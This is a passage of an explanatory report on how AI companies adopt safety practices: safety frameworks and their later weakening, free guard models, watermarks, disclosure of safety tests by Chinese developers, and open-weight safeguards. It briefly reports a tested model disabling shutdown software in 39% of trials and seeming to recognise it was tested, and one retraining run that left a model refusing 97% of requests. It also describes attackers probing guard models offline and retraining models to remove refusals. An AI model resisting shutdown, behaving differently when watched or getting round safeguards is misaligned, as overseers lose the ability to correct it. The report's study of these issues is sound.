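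This is an encouraging reply to the uneven-adoption objection, but the simulations had at least 100 companies, whereas in reality only a handful build the most advanced AI. The model also assumes that careless companies bear the losses from a disaster themselves, so it leaves out harm to others, which is the main reason laggards neglect safety in the threshold model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states in which a disaster harms both. In the model, safety research can increase the danger by making a state more willing to use a more powerful version of the technology. Suppose the cautious version has a 4% chance of disaster and the powerful one 20%, so the state chooses the cautious one. If research cuts the 20% to 10% and the state switches, the risk rises from 4% to 10%. If research cut it to 3% instead, everyone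 would be safer even after the switch.

Their model also casts doubt on the idea that the most reckless competitor takes the lead. A state far behind tends to give up, and one that has caught up has less reason to gamble. The state most willing to cut corners is a capable one slightly behind a rival whose victory it would regard as a disaster.

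## Safety frameworks of AI companies

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Unlike training on human feedback, which made models more useful as well as better behaved, a framework offers customers little they would notice, and it can delay a release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at least twelve companies now have one. Most of these companies commit to very little in their frameworks, and several have since weakened their most demanding promises.

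### What a framework contains

In a safety framework, an AI company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Deciding early should make it harder to find excuses when a release date is close. The idea comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates it to 2023.

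OpenAI's framework shows how the parts of a safety framework fit together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes OpenAI's framework in detail.

1. OpenAI sets thresholds. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. For each risk it tracks, it describes a High and a Critical level of ability that would make such harm more likely.
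2. It tests each new model automatically, and may follow up with deeper checks, such as asking experts to try to misuse the model.
3. It matches safeguards to the result. A model at the High level needs protection against theft and misuse. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has adequate safeguards.
4. Staff send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and they can do so without the group. The board can reverse their decision.

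Most thresholds are described in words, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself is more precise. A model reaches it by producing an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

The other leading companies follow the same outline but differ in how they set thresholds and who makes the decision.

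| Company | Thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two levels for each of four risks, including weapons and sabotage by the AI itself | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who report to the board and a separate trust |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for each risk | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for each risk, with a recommended level of security for each | An "appropriate governance function" that the company does not name |
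| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk, partly based on test scores | Company leaders, with no power for the board over releases |
| xAI | Numerical limits for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control | Nobody named |

### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each voluntarily promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to METR (2025).

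| Date | New frameworks |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| By the end of 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Meta, xAI (draft) |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| August 2025 | xAI (final version) |

The deadline seems to have prompted companies to finish their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve by March, so the increase came within weeks of the Paris summit. Some of these companies may have been planning a framework anyway, but seven of them are unlikely to have finished at almost the same time by chance.

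METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still has the same twelve companies. It also lists six that signed in Seoul but have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Twelve of the 20 signatories have therefore kept their promise, whereas all 20 car makers in the braking pledge met its first target.

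Four of the nine leading companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had no safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments made in Seoul either. The three Chinese companies in the group, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had signed a set of domestic safety commitments, but one of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

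### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". If such a company builds one of the best models while taking visible precautions, competitors can no longer claim that safety is impractical. Customers, employees and governments begin to expect the same precautions from every company, and those without them look irresponsible. In the threshold model, the leader's example raises R, the gain in sales or reputation. It also lowers c, the cost, because competitors have a document to copy.

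Anthropic often uses its own framework as an example of a safety practice that spread to other developers, and the early history partly supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within eight months of its publication, although no law required them to. Besides competition, they faced pressure from the British government, which had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in autumn 2023. Meta took 17 months and released Llama 3 and several successors in the meantime. xAI took almost two years to finish its framework.

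The main reply is that competition may push companies to be safer without ensuring that all of them act safely. This matters because many of the risks these frameworks cover depend on the least careful company. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every model on the market. If eleven of twelve equally capable models refuse and the twelfth assists, that person still gets help, however much safer the other eleven become.

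Competition also works better on faults that bother customers, such as agents that delete their files. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service has little reason to care whether the developer tested the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. Customers like the bank can't easily tell whether a developer follows its safety framework, so the reputation that the race to the top relies on comes mostly from publishing one.

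Public rankings have not led every laggard to improve. Between late 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period.

### What the twelve frameworks promise

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four areas:

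- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures whether it has gone too far.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring.
- Governance covers who decides and who checks the decision.

On each criterion, a framework scored from 0% if it did not mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

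| Company | Governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
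| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision anyone had written for each criterion. That is three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%. To illustrate the method with two equally weighted criteria, if one company scored 90% and 10% and another scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the higher-scoring provision for each criterion would average 70%.

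Some of the best provisions come from companies that don't build the most advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, is the only company with a dedicated committee of managers for AI risk, and it promises annual outside audits. Nvidia promises regular safety drills.

### Adoption problem or innovation problem?

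Stelling and colleagues suggest that the weak scores may have different causes in different areas. In governance, the problem looks like one of adoption. The median score is 20%, while a framework combining the companies' best practices would score 75%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, so AI companies could borrow these practices. Yet only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive position dedicated to overseeing its framework, and seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit.

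In risk analysis, the median score is 17%, and even a framework combining the companies' best practices would score only 39%. There is no established way to calculate how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, or how much a given safeguard reduces that chance. Low scores here may therefore reflect a need to invent better methods.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much companies could improve by copying their peers. In governance, the median company falls 80 points short of a perfect score and could gain 55 of those points, or 69%. In risk analysis, it falls 83 points short and could gain 22, or 27%.

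However, the best score in an area depends on what companies have chosen to promise, which may be less than they could promise. No company scores above 10% on setting a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often attempts to get around them succeed. Gray Swan and other testers already measure these success rates, so a company could commit to a maximum. Working out what maximum would keep the danger acceptably low is harder and may need new research.

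Another low score comes partly from a company abandoning a practice. All twelve frameworks score 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The first version of OpenAI's framework provided for a team to do this, but later versions dropped the provision. In that first version, OpenAI wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The innovation problem in risk analysis and identification is probably real, but smaller than the scores suggest.

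Even borrowed governance practices cost money. A company that spends billions on computing power can easily afford to hire a risk officer, but the position is useful only if the officer has the authority to delay a major release, which could be very expensive.

Loss of control means that an AI system escapes human supervision or works against it. Safeguards against this are a clearer case of an innovation problem, because the leaders don't have a solution for laggards to copy. The median score for these safeguards is 6%, and the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies hope to do.

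### Documents and conduct

The study measures what companies wrote, so a company can raise its score without changing what it does. xAI's framework included a promise to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report of those results. A company could also have better safety practices than it describes in public. A framework scores points for including a practice even if the company would carry it out badly. For example, a danger threshold raises the score even if it is so high that no model will cross it in time.

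Smaller companies may find it easier to write ambitious policies because their models are unlikely to reach the thresholds soon. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasoning for every score, but G42's top scores on several governance criteria help to raise the 75% figure and make the gap between median and best practice in governance look larger.

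Looking beyond the written frameworks changes the ranking. Meta scored 21% in the study and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, an independent project that does look beyond them, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to label content made by AI and to protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was just over half of the available points. Companies scored highest on content provenance, which means marking text, images or video so that people can tell where it came from. They scored lowest on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and eleven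 of the sixteen scored zero.

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's security the way they can check whether its images carry a mark, so the Future of Life Institute leaves the protection of weights out of its grades. The low scores on security may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect, since developers have their own reasons to guard their models' weights, which are among their most valuable assets. Still, the public can't tell which companies protect their weights well, so a company loses no business by neglecting them.

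On 29 September 2026, President Trump published a new accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All six already had safety frameworks, so the accord did not bring in any company without one.

### How companies weakened their promises

A company can easily reverse its adoption of a safety framework, because it can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that both frameworks had become less specific during 2025.

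In its draft safety framework of February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" notify them, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing. The draft also contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final version no longer contained them. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that xAI changed the document because of Grok 4.

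Google DeepMind's safety framework had defined one threshold as AI that could greatly speed up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The next version replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to test. The company also removed the names of the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. It may have continued the same practices, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the earlier wording.

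Neither company clearly explained these changes. A safety policy sometimes needs to change as a company learns, and a public list of revisions with reasons would help readers tell whether a change improved the policy or weakened it.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors are less careful. In the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the company reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released an equally dangerous model without similar protection, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a Meta model might not meet it if a competitor's model were equally dangerous.

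OpenAI's version has more conditions. The company may adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor only if doing so doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its protections remain stronger than the competitor's.

The argument for such clauses is that strict rules can hurt the company that follows them without making anyone safer. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model loses sales and prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has made a similar point about fixed thresholds.

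When companies judge their models' risks against those of other companies' models, the level of risk they accept can rise over time. Suppose, hypothetically, that existing models create a 2% annual risk of a catastrophe, and each company considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than half a percentage point. Ten such releases could raise the annual risk to 7% without any company breaking its policy. A limit on total risk would stop this increase much earlier.

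### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, regardless of what competitors did. It removed this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sabina Nong, who led the research for the AI Safety Index, says in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same. METR's *Published company policies* lists seven other revisions of the policy since the first version in 2023, including four after version 3.0.

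In a long explanation published with the new policy, Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to influence them. Critics have raised the same worry about safety research, that careful companies will fall behind, and it fits the game theorists' model of an AI race.

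The argument against pausing alone is reasonable if a pause would last long enough for Anthropic to lose its position and competitors would be less careful with the lead. But every company can make the same argument. If each one will pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises either by pausing together or by never pausing. For a pause to happen, someone has to move first or organise a joint agreement, and the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to moving first.

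The revised policy is stricter in some other respects. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and allows for outside review. The board and the company's separate oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. These provisions make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine, but they don't require it to stop.

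### The 2026 AI Safety Index

Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D, Alibaba and Z.ai a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned theirs completely. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the results, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was "demonstrably unsafe".

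OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one the same year, so neither was following Anthropic's retreat of February 2026. Anthropic's own policy had such a clause by May 2025. These dates only partly support one reviewer's argument that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It seems more likely that all three companies were responding to the same competition, though Anthropic's change may have made it easier for the others to keep their weaker promises.

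The institute campaigns for binding limits on AI, and companies can improve their grades by answering its survey or endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised, so it is not a neutral observer. But the companies' own documents show the weakened promises, and SaferAI independently found several of the same changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to write parts of it into law.

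By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support it. But they wanted leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business to competitors. He thinks only binding standards for everyone can solve this.

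On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No competitor was known to have followed by 5 December, though they had had less than a week to respond.

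## Free safety tools and open-weight AI models

Frontier safety frameworks commit AI companies to testing their models and adding safeguards, and much of the software for both is free. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba have published filters that anyone can add to a chatbot, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software. Even so, not every company has adopted safety measures like these. Researchers who checked 50 AI image generators in 2025 found that only 19 marked their images in a way a computer could detect. Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and September 2026, but only nine of those models had safety test results published by launch. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so people who download them can remove any safeguards the developer added.

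### What companies can use for free

| Tool | Released by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta, 2023 | Classifies harmful requests and answers |
| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | Classifies harmful requests and answers |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | Classifies harmful requests and answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | Classifies text by rules that the user writes |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | Runs tests on a model and scores the results |
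| Petri | Anthropic, 2025 | Uses AI models to look for bad behaviour in another model |
| SynthID | Google DeepMind, 2023 | Hides a mark in AI-made images, text and other content |
| C2PA | Industry coalition, 2022 | Attaches a signed record of origin to a file |

The first four are guard models, language models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and flag anything harmful. Inspect lets two organisations run the same test in the same way, so they can compare results. With Petri, one AI model plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test, and another grades the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

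SynthID and C2PA help people recognise AI-made content. A language model chooses each word partly at random from several likely ones, and SynthID's text version uses a secret key to bias those choices slightly. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can find the pattern in a long enough passage. C2PA attaches a record of where a file came from. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but the record is easy to delete, and social media sites often remove such data automatically.

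### How a guard model works

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its guard model in detail in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). In a chatbot, it could work as follows.

1. The user sends a request, and the chatbot's software passes it to the guard model along with a list of harmful categories, such as violence, self-harm and personal information.
2. The guard model labels the request safe, controversial or unsafe, and names the category if there is one.
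3. If the label is acceptable, the request goes to the main model, which writes an answer.
4. The guard model labels the answer and notes whether it is a refusal.
5. The software shows the user the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

The company running the chatbot chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Alibaba trained the model on more than a million examples. Some came in pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so the model would not learn to treat "how to make" as a warning sign.

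The Qwen Team compared its model with others using the F1 score, which is

2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful items that the model flags. The best possible score is 100%. The table shows average scores, with each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | English requests | English answers | Chinese requests | Chinese answers |
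|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 75.9 | 67.5 | 44.1 | 56.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7) | 87.0 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 |

These averages overstate how well Qwen3Guard would work in practice, because they use whichever of its two modes scored higher on each test. A company has to pick a mode without knowing what its users will ask. In either mode alone, the larger Qwen3Guard averages about 86 on English requests, slightly below PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese also comes partly from Alibaba's own test on politically sensitive topics, where it scored 89 on requests in strict mode and Llama Guard 4 scored 19.

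One drawback of borrowing a filter, as that test suggests, is that the borrower also adopts its developer's idea of harm. Guard models differ considerably in what they block. On one lenient benchmark, the larger Qwen3Guard scored 83 in loose mode and 69 in strict mode, while on a stricter benchmark it scored 76 in loose mode and 91 in strict mode. OpenAI lets companies write their own rules, which avoids some of this problem but requires each company to write good ones.

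### The costs of running one

Wrongly blocked requests can cost a company more than the software does, because the affected users may go to a competitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets a million requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. Its guard model catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It blocks 9,000 harmful requests and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless.

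A guard model can also slow the chatbot down. Most free ones check only finished answers, so if an answer takes ten seconds to write, a cautious company has to make the user wait ten seconds to see any of it. Alibaba therefore built a second version of its guard model that checks text as the chatbot produces it. The chatbot can then show its answer immediately and stop if something harmful appears, but this version is somewhat less accurate, and the user may already have seen the beginning of the answer.

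Licence terms are a smaller obstacle. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying. Meta's own terms for Llama Guard and Google's for ShieldGemma prohibit some uses, and Meta's also require very large competitors to ask for permission. In the threshold model, the licence fee, f, is zero for nearly everyone, which leaves c, which covers computing power, engineers' time, delay and annoyed customers.

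### Who uses the tools

Nobody outside the industry can tell how many products use a guard model, because the model runs on the company's own servers and leaves no trace in the answers. Download counts are a poor substitute because one researcher may download a model dozens of times, while a company with a hundred million users needs to download it only once.

Use in research is easier to document. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses Qwen3Guard to classify text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares a new method with the version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it is generated. Neither paper shows that a company has used the filter in a product for its customers.

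The known users of the testing software are mostly organisations that already specialise in safety. METR replaced its own system with Inspect, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri. Sharing the software saves careful testers a lot of duplicated work, but these examples are little evidence of whether laggards use it.

Marks on images are the exception, because an outsider can look for them in the finished product. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They generated at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for hidden marks and read the companies' documentation and any public code.

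| Type of image generator | Number tested | Number with machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Runs on another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open-source model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

The total of 19 includes five generators that marked only some of their images. It could be too low, since some developers keep their detectors secret. Meta, for instance, reports using an invisible watermark but has not released a detector for it.

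Large developers have reasons to mark images as AI-made. Many run a search engine or social network, where they may be liable for harmful fakes. They also want to keep AI-made images out of their training data, because models trained on too much AI output get worse. A small app maker gets neither benefit, and its customers often want images that pass as real.

Visible labels were even rarer. Only nine generators added one, and five of those let users avoid it. Three of the five labelled only images made with the free version, so customers could pay to avoid the label. For such a company, the threshold model's R (the gain in sales from adopting the method) is negative.

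Twelve of the 19 generators attached data to the image file that anyone can easily remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. One used both. In six of the eight cases, the company did not mention the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it with a detector for a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their popular image models. The companies behind these six generators may have adopted the watermark without choosing it, as many site owners did with web encryption. But many other generators built on the same developers' models had no detectable watermark, so a safeguard can easily get lost when one company builds on another's work.

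Hugging Face provides small web tools that let visitors try a model. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five of them, and none marked its images. Hugging Face could add a mark to every image its web tools produce, but that would not affect people who download a model and run it themselves.

The 38% figure is probably out of date, because the EU has required AI companies to mark their output since August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 signatories of the EU's code of practice have promised to provide detectors. Anthropic now watermarks text too, two years after Google began. But the law doesn't require an independent audit of the marks or a common test of how well they work, and the paper warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". A company can comply by using a watermark that disappears when someone rewrites a few sentences.

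### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

Free testing software makes it cheaper to check a model before release, but a developer still has to run the tests and may not like the results. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, counted how often nine leading Chinese developers published test results for their releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

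| Models released | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

China Economic Review notes that the companies may have run tests privately, so the count measures disclosure rather than testing. But outsiders can't rely on private results, and customers can't compare them.

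The few published results were often late or narrow. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news report on the count, adds that results for 16 models came out only after release, a median of 42 days later and at most 349. Of the nine documents available by launch, only four covered the model's behaviour. Only three documents reported tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

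The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. An average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions, and a developer might reasonably test a new model thoroughly without repeating every test for each variant. Models from 2021 also had far fewer dangerous abilities. But 93% of releases of reasoning models, which are newer and more capable, also had no published result. The count includes no American companies, so it can't be used to measure how far the Chinese companies are behind them.

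Chinese organisations have begun to fill part of the gap. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier versions in several tests, including some involving blackmail. When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

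Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had earlier assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and the newsletter Import AI judged that their concerns and results were much like those of Western researchers. The Chinese government was slower to organise testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear set up to test advanced models. By July 2026 the authorities had started building a national safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

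A company that publishes few test results is not necessarily behind in other respects. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting gave companies there a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators.

Some Chinese developers are also becoming more cautious. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have tested the safety of its open-weight model V3.2 before releasing it. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a similar change at MiniMax. The company found that its new model, M4, could break some modern encryption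 schemes and attack MiniMax's own systems, which gave it more reason than usual to act. It restricted some abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions.

### When users control the safeguards

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and can ban users who keep trying to get around the safeguards. With an open-weight model, the developer controls only the training. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters and, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build, retrain it to stop refusing. The licence may forbid this, but the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers or take back copies of the model.

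After a developer adopts a safeguard for an open-weight model, each user decides separately whether to keep it. A bank that uses the model for customer service has good reason to keep its responses polite and legal, but a fraudster does not. If 99% of users kept every safeguard, the models would be much safer for ordinary customers, but the remaining 1% would probably include most of the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

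This matters more as open-weight models spread. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Peter Hall sees the popularity of Chinese models as a sign of the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A House Homeland Security Committee investigation (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, but that much of this use is hard to track. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* urges governments to find out how people deploy the models before making policy. Without that information, nobody can tell how many users keep the safeguards in place.

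Users can also add safeguards that the developer left out. A hospital could use Llama Guard to screen a DeepSeek model's inputs and outputs, or retrain the model to be safer. The Qwen Team tried retraining on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using Qwen3Guard to reward safe answers to a set of mostly harmful requests. An independent classifier rated 65% of the model's answers as safe before the training and 100% afterwards, but the model's refusal rate had reached 97%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98% of answers were safe and the refusal rate was 5%, lower than before any training.

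The better version lost about one percentage point on a test of scientific knowledge, or nearly five when it reasoned before answering. When the model answered directly, a second, stricter judge rated only 87% of its answers as safe. Still, the experiment suggests a small company could make an open-weight model considerably safer with free tools.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that users can't easily remove. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, so that it has less dangerous knowledge for users to recover later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. These models performed as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and were much harder to teach the missing knowledge than models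 with safeguards added after training. Filtering increased the computing power needed for training by less than 1%.

This approach has limits. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if the user supplies it, for instance from a web search. The approach also works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability whether the goal is to fix or exploit it, so a developer can't remove one use without damaging the other.

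Other researchers train a finished model so that later attempts to change it are more likely to fail. Early methods looked promising until independent teams got past them by slightly varying the attack. None of these methods yet makes an open-weight model safe against someone with skill, time and money, although a partial safeguard can deter people who have less of each.

A developer can also test the altered model before release. In 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It judged that even this version did not reach the High level in its safety framework. Other developers could copy the procedure, but it requires skilled staff, and a bad result would be a reason not to release the model.

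For an open-weight developer, safety is mostly an innovation problem. Filtering the training data is closer to an adoption problem, since the method is public and adds little to the cost of training. However, the filtering has to happen before training begins, so a developer that doesn't consider safety until launch is too late to use it.

### Whether to give safety tools away

Free release helps most when a company already wants a safeguard but lacks the resources to develop one. Building a guard model from scratch takes experts and a large set of examples, which a small company is unlikely to have. Free release also lets outsiders check how well a tool works. Rijsbosch and colleagues could look for Google's image watermark and the watermark in the free library because the detectors were public, but they had to rely on Meta's statements about its own watermark.

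Common tools could also give customers and regulators a minimum to ask for. With Inspect, for example, a customer can ask a developer to run a named test and compare the result with a competitor's. Guard models are less suitable as a shared standard, because a company could meet a rule requiring one with a weak filter or a good one set too loosely.

The main argument against free release is that it helps attackers. Someone with a copy of a guard model can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through, then use it on a chatbot that relies on the same model. If the attacker had to practise on the real chatbot, the company might notice and block the account. Likewise, a forger can use a public watermark detector to check whether they have removed the watermark.

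The risk that attackers will study a freely available filter seems acceptable for most guard models. A company can combine the filter with private checks, adjust it to its own product and watch for repeated attempts. A company with no filter is easier to attack than one whose filter the attacker has studied. The argument for secrecy is stronger for watermarks, because a forger needs to succeed only once and can work offline. Developers could keep the watermark key private and let trusted auditors use the detector.

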